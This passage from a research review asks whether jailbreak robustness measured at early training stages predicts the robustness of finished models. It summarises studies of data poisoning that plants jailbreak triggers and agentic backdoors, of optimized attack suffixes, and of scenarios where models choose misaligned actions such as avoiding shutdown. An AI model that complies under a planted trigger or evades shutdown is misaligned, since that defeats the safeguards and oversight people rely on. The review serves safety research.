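Lu, Tang and Cavallaro also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web-text branch and only 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. A second arithmetic task gave a similar result.

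The experiment also worked on Pythia, an older model family, where the order of the two branches reversed between SFT and DPO. The web-text branch refused more after SFT (84.3% compared with 79.6%) but less after DPO (59.0% compared with 69.1%). Choosing the branch with the higher score after SFT would therefore have meant choosing the one that scored ten points worse after DPO.

The effect nearly vanished when the 500 million tokens were a tiny share of pretraining:

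| Tokens seen before the final 500 million | Final window as a share of these | Advantage of the safety-text branch |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The middle figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across repetitions. The last row is less reassuring about commercial models than it looks, because they train on trillions of tokens but also have far larger final windows. The smaller Olmo 3 model's midtraining, for example, was about 1.7% as long as its pretraining. If the effect depends on this proportion, ordinary midtraining is large enough to produce it, though nobody has tested this at full scale.

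The relevance of these results to jailbreaks is less clear. The researchers ran no jailbreaks, and they counted refusals by matching stock phrases. Scoring with WildGuard confirmed the difference in refusals but showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the answers were. The safety-text branch of Olmo 2 also refused more harmless requests. So the experiment shows that the refusal rate after SFT can be a poor predictor of the refusal rate one stage later, but robustness to attack might be easier or harder to predict.

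Looking inside the models after SFT would not have helped much either. The refusal direction did not cleanly separate the two branches, and DPO changed the weights of both by almost the same amount. The difference appeared only when the researchers trained the models further, which suggests testing each candidate checkpoint by running a short trial of the next stage and measuring what it loses. A little evidence suggests this could work. In a run with different preference data and about a third as many training steps, the web-text branch lost 9.1 points and the safety-text branch lost 6.8, the same order as in the full run.

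### Starting safety data earlier or later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues compared models at more stages, including the base model. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and warning tags from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining*. Three models received this material from the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%, and saw only safe text until then. A fourth saw only safe text throughout.

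They tested each model as a base model, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after further training on harmless mathematics problems. They also attacked each model with suffixes optimized for that model. For every test, they generated answers both with ordinary sampling and with the search that avoids continuations likely to lead to a warning tag.

| Test | Safest starting point, ordinary sampling | Safest starting point, tag-avoiding search |
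|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After the mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimized suffixes | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

On harmful requests without an attack, the base model's results were a fair guide to the next stage. With ordinary sampling, the same two starting points led before and after instruction tuning. The mathematics training then changed the order somewhat, since the 60% start dropped out of the lead. (The paper is not quite consistent here: its text gives 20% as the best start and a chart caption gives 0% or 20%.)

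The last row is the most relevant to jailbreak testing. With ordinary sampling, the timing of the safety data affected how often models answered plain harmful requests but did not noticeably change their resistance to optimized suffixes. With the tag-avoiding search, the order reversed, so the model that was safest on plain requests was not the most robust under attack. The rate of unsafe answers to plain requests therefore did not predict the ranking under attack, even among models at the same stage of training.

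A measure of the models' internal activations was no better a predictor. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using each model's last layer, and it worked best on the models trained on the safety data from the start. That matches the models' ranking on plain requests with the tag-avoiding search, but not with ordinary sampling.

The differences between schedules may be partly due to chance. The researchers appear to have pretrained one model per schedule, and Chang and colleagues found that even two models pretrained separately on the same data were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks. Models that start safety training earlier also see more safety text in total, although the researchers point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer.

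### When the worse base model ends up better

A base model's bad score can even be a good sign. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

| Toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
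|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The researchers think this happens because a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. They found some support for this in the models' activations. If they are right, a model's later safety depends more on how well it distinguishes toxic text than on how readily the base model produces it, which is what the base model's score measures.

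They also attacked the base models with optimized suffixes, which succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 82% for the other. When they steered the models' activations away from toxicity, the rates fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other. The order of the two models reversed again, but with 200 requests the gap of 7.5 points could be due to chance.

Larger differences between base models seem more likely to last through post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The base model trained on extra stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained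 on ordinary data. After both models went through the same SFT and DPO and were told in a system prompt to behave well, the rates were 9% and 34%.

The best base model was therefore still the best after post-training, but the order of the others changed. The worst base model, which had been trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI, chose badly 51% of the time, yet after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary data. These scenarios test a model's choices without any attacker, so they are only loosely related to jailbreaks.

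### Jailbreaks planted in the training data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) deliberately planted weaknesses in models and followed them through training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% malicious text. One version of the malicious text taught the model to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger phrase appeared. Other versions taught it to produce gibberish, reveal its prompt, or favor certain products and false facts.

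After SFT and DPO, the other three planted behaviors were still measurable, but the jailbreak was not. Even with the trigger, models with the planted jailbreak gave unsafe answers about as often as clean models did. This is likely because safety training directly trains models not to comply with harmful requests, whereas nothing in ordinary post-training trains them not to produce gibberish after an odd phrase.

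The trigger still had an effect, often making the model's answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full Olmo models, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer in response to it. A more capable model might keep the jailbreak, so the result is weak evidence that post-training removes such weaknesses in general. The researchers also judged the base models only from examples, so there is no base-stage success rate to compare with the final one.

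Later training stages can deactivate a jailbreak planted earlier. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted one during SFT, and DPO on clean data deactivated it. Other planted behaviors can become more visible in later stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that a test of the base model would have missed because it barely shows there. It appears after SFT and survives DPO and reinforcement learning.

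### Cheap tests and the capability gap

Full jailbreak testing is slow, so researchers have looked for quick measurements that predict its result. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, 2025) attacked 33 open models with six methods. They tried 727 attacked versions of each of 300 harmful requests and counted the attack on a request as successful if any version worked. They then checked how well three quicker tests ranked the models: sending the request unaltered, prefilling the answer, and optimizing artificial token vectors.

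To compare two rankings of $n$ models, they used Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across model families, the unaltered requests did best, with a correlation of 0.94, and the other two tests reached 0.79 and 0.90. An unaltered request took about one second of computing, compared with 1,731 seconds for the full set of attacks.

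Testing models with unaltered requests predicts their robustness ranking much better than it predicts how often attacks will succeed. Most models answered fewer than 5% of the unaltered requests, but attacks succeeded far more often against many of these models. The test also became unreliable with fewer than about 50 requests, because models that occasionally answer such requests often scored exactly zero.

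The correlation of 0.94 seems to conflict with the results of Sam and colleagues, whose ranking on plain requests didn't hold under attack. The range of models probably explains much of the difference. Beyer and colleagues included models that almost any attack could break and others hardened against attacks, and such different models are easy to rank. Checkpoints from similar training runs are much closer in robustness. Wang, He and colleagues' first Danube model shows that a score on plain requests can miss a loss of robustness, since DPO left its unsafe rate on those requests almost unchanged while attacks became more successful.

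Estimating how robust a checkpoint is now also differs from forecasting how robust it will be after more training. Beyer and colleagues estimated current robustness. They included checkpoints from throughout robustness training, and the low-compute tests tracked its progress, but this training started from a finished assistant. None of their models was a base model or came from the middle of pretraining. The same applies to a newer approach in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which estimates a model's susceptibility from the stored responses of previously tested models.

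General ability is another candidate. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as attackers and tested more than 600 pairings of an attacker with one of 29 target models. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and found that attacks succeeded less often as the target's score rose relative to the attacker's. For most targets, a simple formula described the attack success rate $s$:

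$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = k\,[\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)] + b$$

Here $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The median values across targets were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. For an attacker that scores 60%, the formula gives these success rates:

| Target's score | Predicted attack success rate |
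|---|---|
| 40% | 65% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 8% |

This suggests that a team of fixed skill will find an early, less capable checkpoint easier to break than its successor, even if both have had equally good safety training. But the formula can't replace a test of the safeguard. GPT-4 scored almost the same on exams before and after post-training, so a formula based only on ability would predict nearly the same attack success rate for the base model and the finished assistant.

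All 29 targets were finished models. The formula probably works because most of them had roughly similar safety training. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their ability would predict. Panfilov and colleagues think this was because of unusually heavy safety training. They suggest that the amount of computing power used for such training might be a better measure of a model's defenses, but developers rarely disclose that figure.

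### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have attacked every stage of several training runs and checked whether the early results rank the runs in the same order as the final results. The experiment would need many pretraining runs with different data and random seeds, because the branches in Lu, Tang and Cavallaro all came from one run. Researchers would give every run the same post-training and save checkpoints midway through pretraining, at the end of pretraining, and after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. A second arm should change the safety data between the early test and the final model, since developers often do this and it strongly affects which attacks work.

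At each stage, the researchers would run the same attack methods with the same computing budget but optimize the attacks again, because prompts tuned on one checkpoint could make another look robust when it just has different weaknesses. They would also need to test unaltered harmful requests, harmless requests wrapped in the same way as the attacks, and several chat templates for the base models. They should also check the judge's labels separately at each stage.

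The main result would be the rank correlation, across training runs, between attack success rates at each stage and those of the final model. Estimating it precisely would take many runs. If the measured correlation were 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0 to 0.9 with ten runs and roughly 0.3 to 0.8 with thirty. Repeating the attacks on each checkpoint would show how much of any disagreement between the rankings is measurement noise.

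A high correlation with the finished model's robustness would not by itself justify early attacks, because an easier measurement might predict it just as well. Researchers should therefore check whether early attack results improve on a forecast from the model's general ability and its rate of unsafe responses without an attack, both measured at the same stage. They should also compare the attacks with a short trial of the next training stage, which might show more about how well refusals will last.

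The attacks would take much less compute than pretraining. At the speed that Beyer and colleagues report, attacking 30 runs at five stages with 100 requests each would take about 7,200 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 such hours for each of their pretraining runs. Using small models that others have already trained could save much of that compute. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their post-trained models, along with the judge's label for every prompt, and Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints covering pretraining, SFT and DPO. The second set is less suitable because its models differ in size and most contain planted behaviors, but it would be enough for a first attempt.
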